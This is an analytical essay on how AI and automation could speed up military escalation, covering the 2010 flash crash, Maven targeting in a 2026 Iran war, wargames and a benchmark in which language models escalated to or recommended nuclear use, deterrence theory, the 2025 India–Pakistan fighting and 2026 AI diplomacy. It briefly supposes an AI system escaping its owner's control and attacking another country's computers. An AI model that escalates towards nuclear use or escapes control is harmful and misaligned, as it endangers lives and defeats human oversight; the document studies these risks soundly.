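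The fall spread to ordinary shares and wiped out about $1 trillion, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. Then the exchange's computers halted trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers returned, and most prices recovered within about half an hour. American prosecutors later blamed part of the fall on a London trader who had been placing orders he meant to cancel. A military opponent would have far more reason to feed false signals into an automated system.

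Defense One (2015) compared the 2010 crash with the Soviet false alarm of 1983 and concluded that a person in the decision process can act as a "human circuit breaker". That worked for Petrov, who had minutes, but no person could have stepped in during those 14 seconds in 2010, and an automatic halt stopped the crash. Militaries may therefore need to set limits in advance, for example by letting a system jam drones but requiring an order before it shoots at them.

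A halt would be much harder to arrange in a war. An exchange can stop every trader at once because they all trade through its computers. Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no such fail-safe. A state that paused alone would let its opponent attack without being fired on. The crash also ended partly because low prices attracted buyers, but a navy losing ships has more reason to fire its remaining missiles. Nobody can reverse the sinking of a ship, whereas exchanges cancelled some of the most extreme trades after the crash.

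War is in some ways slower than trading, because missiles take minutes to arrive and ships take hours to move. A flash war is therefore most plausible in computer networks, electronic jamming and close encounters between drones, and it would need some further step to involve nuclear weapons.

### The pressure to delegate

Human approval becomes a handicap when the other side's weapons act in seconds. If a ship detects a missile 30 kilometres away and the missile covers a kilometre every second, an officer who takes 20 seconds to approve a response leaves the ship's guns only ten. This is why warships have for decades carried guns that can fire automatically. Letting machines shoot down missiles is fairly safe, because doing so does not call for a reply, but letting them launch attacks is more dangerous.

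In an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre argued that militaries do not necessarily want to take people out of these decisions, but that competition may push them to. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, has asked how the United States would respond if its rivals handed decisions to machines that made bad choices but made them faster.

A simple calculation shows why states find it hard to resist delegating decisions to machines. Suppose that delegating raises a state's chance of winning a battle by 20 percentage points, whatever its rival does, and adds one point to the chance of an accidental war. Delegating is then worthwhile for that state if an accidental war would be less than 20 times as bad as losing the battle. If both sides delegate, their advantages cancel out and the chance of an accidental war rises by two points. Both would be better off keeping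 human approval, but neither can easily check what software the other is running.

The same calculation suggests that governments will be much slower to delegate nuclear launches, since a nuclear war would be far more than 20 times as bad as losing a battle. The political scientist Michael Horowitz adds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that militaries want weapons that work and leaders want to control escalation themselves. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of the use of nuclear weapons, though *Arms Control Today* points out that they haven't agreed on definitions.

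The exception may be a state that fears losing its leaders and weapons in a first strike. Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to respond to such a strike. If the system detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and could not contact the leadership, it would give launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Accounts differ on whether it was ever fully operational. An episode of ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* includes the argument that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command today and the United States does not.

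Faster conventional war could also indirectly affect how governments control nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks a government might fear losing so quickly that it would have no time to consider using them. It might then adopt launch on warning or let commanders fire without further orders. But he also notes that nuclear war plans already account for sudden conventional defeat.

### Targeting in the Iran war

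Armed forces already use AI to choose targets at a pace that strains people's ability to approve them. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Newsweek reported that Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. We cannot judge from the pace alone how carefully anyone checked the targets, because ten officers sharing the work would have had about 14 minutes for each one, and a hundred would have had more than two hours.

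One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. American officials cited in press reports blamed out-of-date intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

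These explanations can all be partly true. Software that works as designed will still pass along an outdated target if nobody has updated the records, and an officer in a hurry may approve it. No automated opponent was responding at Minab, so it was not a flash war, but it is a warning that human approval may give little protection when people have to approve strikes at this rate.

### Wargames with people and machines

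RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame in which the speed of the players' autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody had intended. Players also showed resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave these systems, although more autonomy made accidents more likely. Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict. A single exploratory game can show that unintended escalation is possible, but not how often it would happen.

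*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports a more reassuring result. In crisis games held in early 2023, the organisers randomly varied the level of AI, and this had no observable effect on the players' strategies. The result is compatible with RAND's because CSIS tested how people plan when they are unsure how much AI a rival uses, while the escalation in RAND's game came from the speed of the machines.

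### Language models as national leaders

Other researchers have put language models in charge of both sides. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries, and most of the models escalated, often suddenly. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than human experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China. Developers have long since replaced the models used in both studies.

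Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 games between three newer models, each of which led one of two nuclear-armed states. In every turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played 12 games against the others and one against itself, which counts twice in these totals:

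| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened or began an all-out nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The game sometimes replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one to imitate accidents, and both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from such replacements. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

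GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a scenario had a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight games with a deadline. The deadline set the turn after which a loss would be final, but it did not give the model less time to think. The result therefore has more to do with the motive for preventive war than with the danger of short reaction times. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline.

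The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. The side that acted more forcefully in a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game, so conceding led to a loss and had little benefit. Some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Payne counts the models' statements that an opportunity was closing as support for theories about rising and declining powers, but the models may have been repeating their instructions.

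Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models for advice in separate scenarios instead of having them play against each other. They collected about 380,000 answers, around half of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9 per cent of answers.

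Even if a model had a 1.9 per cent chance of recommending nuclear use at each decision, it would do so at least once in about a third of crises that involved 20 independent decisions. Repeated decisions may explain part of the gap between the two studies, though Payne's competitive rules probably explain more.

The models' inconsistency matters more for real governments because they are more likely to ask a model for advice than to let it command. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once would not know that asking again might produce a different answer. The models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising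 the United States (10 per cent), which may partly reflect real differences in doctrine.

Researchers can use simulated games to find this kind of instability and to learn which changes in wording or rules alter a model's choices. They cannot use them to estimate how likely a nuclear war is, because the games have no real stakes and the models were trained on a great deal of Cold War writing that treats small nuclear weapons as usable. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so we do not know whether experts would have threatened nuclear use less often than the models did. An article in War on the Rocks calls for calibrated AI players and for games designed to be run many times. Repeated runs would help with the small number of games in studies like Payne's.

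### Threats that a machine would carry out

A state might also automate its nuclear weapons to frighten an opponent. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the car. Handing the launch decision to a computer could similarly make the threat believable, because the state's leaders could no longer back down.

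Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested this idea with British citizens and 117 members of Parliament. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030 and a vague warning to NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. They then read a version in which Vladimir Putin explicitly threatened a nuclear attack. In one form of the threat, Putin kept the final decision, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically.

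The 2025 preprint of the study, *Out of the Loop*, gives these averages for the MPs:

| | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO acts | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Reluctance to defy the threat (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

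Automation lowered the MPs' support for defying the threat by about 9 percentage points, or roughly ten MPs, compared with when Putin kept the decision. But they did not think an automated attack was significantly more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain about a machine, or may have thought an unprecedented threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters.

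The public reacted more strongly. In a sample of 800, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points and of an accident by about 13. The share strongly opposed to defying Russia rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. When the researchers softened the wording for a second sample of about 1,060, people still found the automated threat more believable, but the effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

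In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a 2026 summary for a general audience, Schwartz and Horowitz write that automated threats were more credible, but they do not separate the two groups. The MPs, who are closer to the people who would actually decide, did not find automated threats more credible. The researchers also told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would find that very hard to prove, because it could claim to have given up control while secretly keeping an override.

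### How AI could give people more time

AI could also give people more time to decide. Horowitz argues that software that recognises a missile launch sooner could restore some of the minutes lost to faster weapons, so leaders could think more carefully. In Marsh's timetable, a president facing a submarine-launched missile with a 12-minute flight had at best three minutes to decide. If software could provide the same confidence as radar two and a half minutes sooner, the president would have five and a half minutes.

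It is uncertain whether software could give a president more time to decide how to respond to a missile attack. Software can analyse data faster, but radar still cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. The extra minutes would have to come from better analysis of satellite data, so the president might be relying on one kind of sensor instead of two.

Better filtering of false alarms may be the larger benefit. Suppose a program stops 95 per cent of false alarms and passes on 99 per cent of real attacks. In the month-long crisis described earlier, with a 10 per cent chance of attack, the chance of a serious false alarm reaching leaders would fall from about 8 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But leaders would have more reason to believe any alarm that reached them, because it would be about 25 times as likely to be real as false, instead of only slightly more likely.

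The program would still reduce the overall risk unless leaders became more than 20 times as likely to fire on a false alarm. If they would have fired on one false alarm in a hundred before, they would have to fire on more than one in five afterwards for the risk to rise. That much extra trust seems unlikely in general, but conceivable in a crisis, when leaders already expect an attack.

The program may also be less accurate than its users think. There are no records of real nuclear attacks to train it on, so engineers would have to use simulated ones, and an enemy might find ways to fool it. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, out of enthusiasm, and perhaps to trust it too little after it has improved. Officers would be less likely to look for the program's mistakes early on, and might ignore its correct warnings later. Training can reduce both problems. Software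 might also catch mistakes that people make when they are tired or frightened.

AI could also leave leaders less time to decide by making a state's nuclear forces easier to find. Drones could follow mobile missile launchers, and seabed sensors could detect submarines in narrow passages. A government that feared losing these forces would have less reason to wait for confirmation of an attack. Horowitz doubts that this will happen soon. Underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly, and watching the submarines' routes would take very many sensors. A mobile launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour would travel 13 kilometres during a missile's 20-minute flight, so the attacker would have to track every launcher continuously and redirect its missiles in flight.

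## What deterrence and institutions can absorb

The case against the whole chain starts with second-strike capability. A government that knows its nuclear weapons would survive an attack can wait out a false alarm, and its rival gains almost nothing by striking first. If both sides have this capability, they can keep arming and quarrelling, even with short warning times, and still avoid war. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026) defines strategic stability similarly, as a situation in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to use nuclear weapons during a conflict.

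The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz took the argument further than almost anyone, claiming in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons to more countries would make war rarer. In a conventional war, a state may sensibly attack if it will probably win, because it can usually survive a defeat, but a state attacking a nuclear power has to be almost certain of escaping retaliation. If the attacker values a conquest at 100 and the loss of several cities at minus 10,000, even a 2 per cent chance of retaliation makes the expected loss, 200, larger than the gain.

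On this view, arms races between nuclear powers waste money but are not very dangerous. HMS *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete because battleships had to fight each other. Missiles do not have to fight each other, so an old one can still destroy a city after the enemy has built better ones. A state that can already retaliate therefore does not need to match its rival's increases, unless the rival comes close to being able to disarm it. In Richardson's terms, its reaction to the rival's arms should fall towards zero.

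Grievances did not worry Waltz either. He saw little connection between how bitterly states hate each other and how much risk they will run, and pointed out that Muammar Gaddafi and Idi Amin became cautious when their rule was in danger. Other states will also take care not to make a nuclear power desperate.

But he set three conditions: part of the force must appear able to survive an attack, its survival must not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm, and nobody must be able to fire the weapons by accident or without permission. He thought even poor states could meet these conditions, because warheads are small and easy to hide. He also thought it fortunate that nuclear weapons were spreading slowly, because rapid change can be unsettling. He therefore assumed, even in this very optimistic theory, that states would have time to adjust.

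The record since 1945 fits Waltz's prediction about war better than his prediction about arms races. When nuclear powers have fought each other directly, as the Soviet Union and China did on their border in 1969, they have kept the fighting limited. But Waltz expected China to be content with a modest force, and thought nuclear weapons would give Pakistan an alternative to a ruinous conventional arms race with India. China is expanding its arsenal quickly, and India and Pakistan have each built well over a hundred warheads while continuing to buy conventional weapons. If governments keep racing when racing is pointless by his logic, they may not follow that logic in a crisis either.

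### Whether AI could cancel nuclear deterrence

Fearon applies similar reasoning to AI in his chapter of the 2025 volume from Perry World House and RAND. To escape nuclear deterrence, a state with very advanced AI would need either a first strike that disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are unlikely, even if the AI is far more capable than people.

A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. If it required 1,000 steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of working, and failures were independent, the strike would have only a 37 per cent chance of success. The attacker would not know the actual odds, because it would have no data from earlier attempts.

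The defender can also easily make the task harder. Waltz imagined a small nuclear state with ten real weapons and ten dummies. An attacker that could not tell them apart and could hit only ten of the twenty would have one chance in 184,756 of destroying all the real ones. Fearon adds that a general can choose between plans by tossing a coin in private, and no computer would have the information needed to predict the result.

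A cyberattack on the systems that carry launch orders could disable many weapons at once, so the calculation that assumes independent steps does not cover it. Fearon suggests disconnecting those systems from other networks and using printed tables of random codes. He also expects any disruption to be temporary, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before it ended. He admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash the officers in charge, but thinks nuclear war might not be among our five biggest problems then.

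Missile defence faces many of the same difficulties. An opponent can add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver its weapons without missiles. Russia's worries about American defences seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. To preserve deterrence, a state might even smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities in advance.

Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win even if its army is weaker. This is why North Korea can deter an American invasion despite its tiny economy. But two countries that both care intensely about the same thing, such as Taiwan, may keep accepting more risk. Second-strike capability takes away the hope of winning a nuclear war, but it doesn't stop countries from competing by taking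 risks.

Timing is the weakest part of Fearon's argument. Even if every threat has a countermeasure, a country that lost confidence in its submarines this year might need a decade to replace them. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore deterrence could bring their own dangers, and that fear of a surprise attack could still matter in an intense crisis. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment similarly argue that AI probably won't end deterrence but could lead to arms races, riskier nuclear postures and dangerously short response times.

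Even if Fearon is wrong, racing is not obviously wiser. Goldstein and Salib, writing for LawAI, argue that the winner of the race will not rule the world if AI leaves deterrence intact, and that if AI undermines deterrence, it will gravely threaten international security whoever wins.

### Whether a faster race could be safer

Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume that the most dangerous period is before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can reason and plan across many fields. Governments then know that something powerful may be coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are to it. She compares this period to 1945–1962, when deep uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Getting through it faster would leave less time for miscalculation. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to simulate how an opponent would interpret a blockade or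 sanctions.

Getting through a period of uncertainty quickly is safer only if the extra speed does not raise the yearly risk of war too much. If the period lasts 20 years and the risk is 1 per cent each year, the total risk is about 18 per cent. If it lasts five years and the yearly risk doubles, the total falls to about 10 per cent. If the yearly risk quadruples over those five years, the total is again about 18 per cent.

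There are reasons to expect a large increase. The same shift in power creates a stronger motive for preventive war when it happens over fewer years. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the volume that competition already leads companies to cut corners on testing and security, and that the consequences will get worse as armed forces adopt the technology. Kreps also assumes that governments can observe each other's progress, for example through published test results and how much computing power is in use. Most of the benefit she describes comes from this openness, which a race does not produce by itself. She acknowledges that a state might do better by staying secretive while its rival opened up.

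### Fallible organisations and frightened leaders

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz and his main critic, Scott Sagan, debate whether new nuclear states can control their arsenals. Waltz thinks they will, because they have every incentive to. Sagan doubts this because armed forces have their own habits and interests, so a national interest in safety does not guarantee that the people handling the weapons will follow safe routines.

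Some of his best evidence came from American forces. On 26 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, a crew at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California launched a long-range missile in a long-scheduled test. The base had meanwhile put nuclear warheads on other missiles there, and nobody had considered how the launch might look to Moscow. More recently, in March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan, and took two days to explain the accident publicly.

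In both cases the other side held back, which Waltz would count as evidence for deterrence. But deterrence works by making leaders afraid to attack, and neither launch was a leader's decision. Cimbala (2017) observes that some of the stronger arguments against the spread of nuclear weapons come from this kind of research on organisations.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press challenge the assumption that nuclear arsenals will survive an attack. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they estimated that the chance of a single American submarine-launched warhead destroying a hardened missile silo had risen from 9 per cent in 1985 to 80 per cent. Two such warheads fired at each of 200 silos would leave about 166 intact at the old rate and 8 at the new one. They argue that better sensors are also making mobile launchers and submarines easier to find.

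Eight surviving missiles could still destroy several cities, so by Waltz's standard even this attack would fail to disarm the victim. But Lieber and Press better explain why arms races continue. A government that has watched its expected number of surviving missiles fall from 166 to 8 will build more missiles or prepare to launch on warning before the number reaches zero. Avey (2023), reviewing books by sceptics of the nuclear revolution, accepts that such pressures exist but notes that they do not affect all nuclear states equally. He adds that, by the sceptics' own account, fear of unintended escalation discourages leaders from going to war.

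Fear of a disarming first strike can cause trouble even when such a strike is not feasible. In his chapter of the Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI. If an attack has a 1 per cent chance of disarming its victim, but the victim's leaders put the chance at 50 per cent, they will prepare for the higher figure, perhaps by spreading launch authority to more officers or by striking before the rival is ready. According to Acton (2018), Chinese and Russian leaders already worry that the United States could attack their nuclear forces with conventional weapons, and that a threat to answer with nuclear weapons might not be believable.

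The attacker can be mistaken too. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns that aggressors often start wars because they expect a new technology to bring quick victory, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. It adds that AI might seem to offer a quick way to eliminate an enemy's leaders. Nuclear weapons should discourage this optimism more than conventional ones, because the attacker would be risking its own cities.

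### Technology as a political choice

Some scholars think this discussion overstates technology's role. Caitlin Talmadge studied three Cold War cases in *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019) and found little evidence that new technology was the main cause of escalation that would not otherwise have happened. *Article Review 137* (Grauer, 2020) summarises her argument that leaders chose to develop the technologies, which then accelerated pressures that had political and military origins. For example, a government that wants to be able to destroy its rival's missiles will pay for accurate warheads and good sensors, and someone who sees only the resulting instability may blame the warheads rather than the policy behind them.

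If Talmadge is right, banning one weapon would help little, because a government with the same aims would look for another. Matthew Kroenig also puts politics ahead of technology, though his conclusion is more partisan. He expects new weapons to reinforce stability if the United States and its allies have them and to threaten it if Russia or China does. Russian and Chinese leaders would presumably say the opposite, and that disagreement is itself dangerous.

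Three cases are too few to settle the question, and technology can matter a great deal without being the original cause. Leaders also inherit weapons they did not choose, and a president with three minutes to respond to a submarine-launched missile cannot undo decisions made decades earlier.

Other studies in the same collection found that the effects of new technology vary. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled investment in cyber weapons and found that as both sides invest more, attackers may benefit at first and defenders later. Jacquelyn Schneider found that crises are more stable when armed forces spread work across many computer networks than when they depend on central ones that an enemy could knock out. Grauer objects that most of the studies consider one technology at a time, whereas states will use several together.

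### How institutions add time or information

Deterrence gives leaders a reason to avoid war but no information about what the other side is doing. Hotlines, notices, rules of conduct and inspections exist partly to provide that information.

In October 1962 one of Khrushchev's letters took nearly 12 hours to reach Kennedy. The two governments agreed to set up a hotline the following June. During the Six Day War of 1967, after Israel mistakenly attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to the ship's aid and not joining the war. A hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

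Faster weapons make hotlines less useful, because people on both sides still need time to decide what to say and whether to believe the other side. They would barely have that time during a seven-minute missile flight between Delhi and Islamabad, and would have none in an exchange between machines. Hotlines are more useful before an attack or between rounds of fighting.

Advance notice of a missile test can keep the other side from mistaking it for an attack. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. India and Pakistan have had a similar agreement since 2005. The benefit is hard to measure because it consists of alarms that did not happen, but tests had caused alarms before the 1988 agreement, including one set off by a Soviet submarine exercise in March 1980.

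A launch notice sent the day before is as useful for a fast missile as for a slow one. But it has to reach the right people, and Norway's notice in 1995 did not. The India–Pakistan notification agreement also leaves out cruise missiles, which both countries now have in large numbers.

Rules of conduct can work even faster. By the late 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other, sometimes causing collisions. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required them to keep their distance and not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at each other, and officers from both navies met every year to discuss complaints. Officers reported fewer dangerous encounters afterwards. During the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, the two fleets crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without clashing. Relations between the superpowers were also improving, so the agreement cannot explain all of the improvement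 at sea, and it did not prevent Soviet ships from deliberately bumping two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988.

Rules that both sides have accepted in advance are probably the best suited of these institutions to autonomous weapons, because they take no time to apply and engineers can build them into a machine. In the imagined strait where jamming one drone led to a battle, an agreement that jamming is not an attack would have stopped the exchange at the second step. But checking that the other navy's software obeys such rules would be much harder than watching how its captains steer.

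Arms limits can restore reaction time directly. In the 1980s the United States stationed Pershing II missiles in West Germany that could reach the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes. A 1987 treaty abolished all American and Soviet land-based missiles of that kind, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them under inspection. The treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it.

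Inspections work better for missiles than for software. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the Perry World House volume, argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look so similar that any inspection able to tell them apart would also expose a state's military and commercial secrets. Two proposals for making AI easier to inspect have no record to judge them by. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example by giving them distinct hardware. Brundage suggests accounting for computing power, since each chip can do only so many calculations a second and inspectors could ask what most of those calculations were for.

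### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 tested much of this at once. The two countries have nuclear weapons, an old dispute over Kashmir, a growing stock of drones and missiles, and a few minutes of warning.

| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| 22 April | Gunmen kill 26 people, mostly tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blames Pakistan, which denies involvement |
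| 7 May | India strikes nine sites that it calls terrorist camps. It loses some aircraft in the air battle that follows |
| 8–9 May | Both sides send large numbers of drones, and India attacks Pakistani air defences |
| 10 May, early morning | India fires missiles at Pakistani air bases. Pakistan attacks Indian bases with missiles and drones |
| 10 May, afternoon | The two armies' directors of military operations speak by hotline and agree to stop at 5 p.m. Indian time |

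India waited two weeks before it attacked, but the fighting lasted only about 88 hours. India first struck alleged camps and said it had deliberately avoided military targets. Before the fighting ended, it also struck air bases near Pakistan's capital. Arms Control Today cites India's attack on nuclear-related infrastructure as an example of what could provoke nuclear retaliation.

The conflict fits Waltz's theory better than it might seem to. He wrote that nuclear deterrence does not cover disputed territory, and Kashmir is a clear case. Neither army tried to invade. Pilots on both sides mostly fired from within their own airspace, and the two countries respected a 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, which covers reactors and similar plants but not air bases. But Waltz also thought nuclear states would not want to fight at all, and this was at least the second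 time India and Pakistan had fought since testing nuclear weapons in 1998.

The new weapons had mixed effects. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Remote Controlled Restraint*, studied the common fear that uncrewed weapons lead states to use force more often, and argued that they can also limit escalation, because a government feels less pressure to avenge a drone than a pilot. Drones made it easier to keep attacking on 8 and 9 May 2025, but neither side had dead aircrew to avenge when its drones were shot down.

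Missiles were more worrying. India's BrahMos cruise missile travels at nearly a kilometre a second. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the armed forces had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether one heading for the Nur Khan air base, near Islamabad, carried a nuclear warhead. The adviser had a political reason to make India look reckless, and India describes the missile as conventional. But if he was even roughly right, there was no time to consult, and Pakistan was safe only because it did not need to respond before the missile landed.

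Accounts differ on what stopped the fighting. Donald Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did and credited American mediation. American officials had been telephoning both capitals, and Pakistan thanked them. India insists that Pakistan asked to talk and the two armies then settled the matter between themselves. A simpler explanation, compatible with both accounts, is that by 10 May each government could tell its public that it had won.

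The hotline helped to end the fighting only once leaders wanted to end it, as we would expect from Talmadge's argument. India's director of military operations said that he had tried to speak to his counterpart soon after the first strikes and that Pakistan had refused. Three days later, the two sides used the same line to agree to stop fighting. South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns*, which applied Talmadge's argument to India and Pakistan before 2025, had also emphasised the two sides' intentions over their weapons.

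The 2025 crisis is less reassuring when compared with earlier ones. India sent ground troops across the line dividing Kashmir in 2016, bombed a site in Pakistan proper in 2019 and hit air bases across Pakistan in 2025. Each crisis ended without disaster, and Indian leaders may have learned that they could go further next time. After the 2025 strikes, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that India would not give in to "nuclear blackmail", and his government announced that it would treat future terrorist attacks as acts of war. India waited two weeks before striking in 2025, but if the government keeps that promise, it may not wait again.

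### Treaties, pledges and talks in 2026

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, and nothing has replaced it since it expired in February. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) warns that the two countries could now enlarge their arsenals for the first time in decades.

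By Waltz's logic, a few hundred more warheads would change nothing, since both countries can already destroy each other. The loss of information probably matters more. While the treaty was working, the two sides exchanged about 25,000 notifications on the location and status of their weapons. Without them, each has to plan against what it suspects the other is doing.

Governments have found it easier to promise that people will control the decision to use nuclear weapons. On ChinaTalk, former officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire say the American promise was added to the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review as a single sentence, which few people in the Pentagon thought important. Britain and France made similar promises later that year, and Presidents Biden and Xi issued a simpler version in 2024. Vaddi declined to call the 2024 version an agreement, describing it as two statements that contained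 the same sentence.

A president could keep these pledges and still rely on an AI-generated warning and choose from AI-generated options. McGuire says that AI should be used throughout American warning and communication systems, as long as the president makes the decision to launch. Arms Control Today's editorial suggests that governments also discuss automatic "firebreaks" to block machine actions that could lead towards nuclear use.

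Diplomacy over AI has moved faster than diplomacy over warheads. In June, Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, called for a new détente built on AI arms control but saw little sign of one. In September, according to Axios, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Like the military hotline, the channel depends on both sides answering, but it could help if an AI system escaped its owner's control and attacked computers in the other country, whose government would otherwise have good reason to suspect a deliberate attack.

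When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The Chinese account said that AI should always remain under human control. Voice of America reported that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement mentioned it. The talks show that both leaders see a shared danger, but have not yet produced anything an inspector could check.

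Other proposals would slow AI development itself. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. OpenAI's leaders suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that the measure they had in mind, how well a model predicts text, would be easy to game.

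In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead want the United States to copy what steadied the Cold War by making its AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack, so that a rival would have little to gain from one. A country that could withstand the loss of some data centres could wait before responding, much as submarines allow a nuclear power to wait. But this would not slow the shift in power, and it could tempt a rival to attack before the work was finished, as moving computers underground could.

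Pacing delays the shift in power itself, which gives rivals more time to bargain beforehand. A wait of 60 to 90 days is several times as long as the Cuban missile crisis. But a wait at American companies would reassure China only if Chinese officials could confirm it, and American companies would have little reason to wait if their Chinese competitors did not.

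## How the pressures combine, and how likely catastrophe is

One way to combine the pressures with what restrains them is to turn the chain into a multiplication:

yearly risk = crises per year × chance that a crisis reaches the brink of war × chance that nobody resolves an error or dispute in time × chance that restraint then fails

Grievances mainly affect how many crises occur, arming mainly affects how likely a crisis is to reach the brink of war, and reaction time mainly affects how likely a problem is to be resolved before someone has to act. Deterrence mainly affects the last factor. The numbers below are only illustrative.

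| | Crises per year | Reaches the brink | Not resolved in time | Restraint fails | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 in 2,000 |
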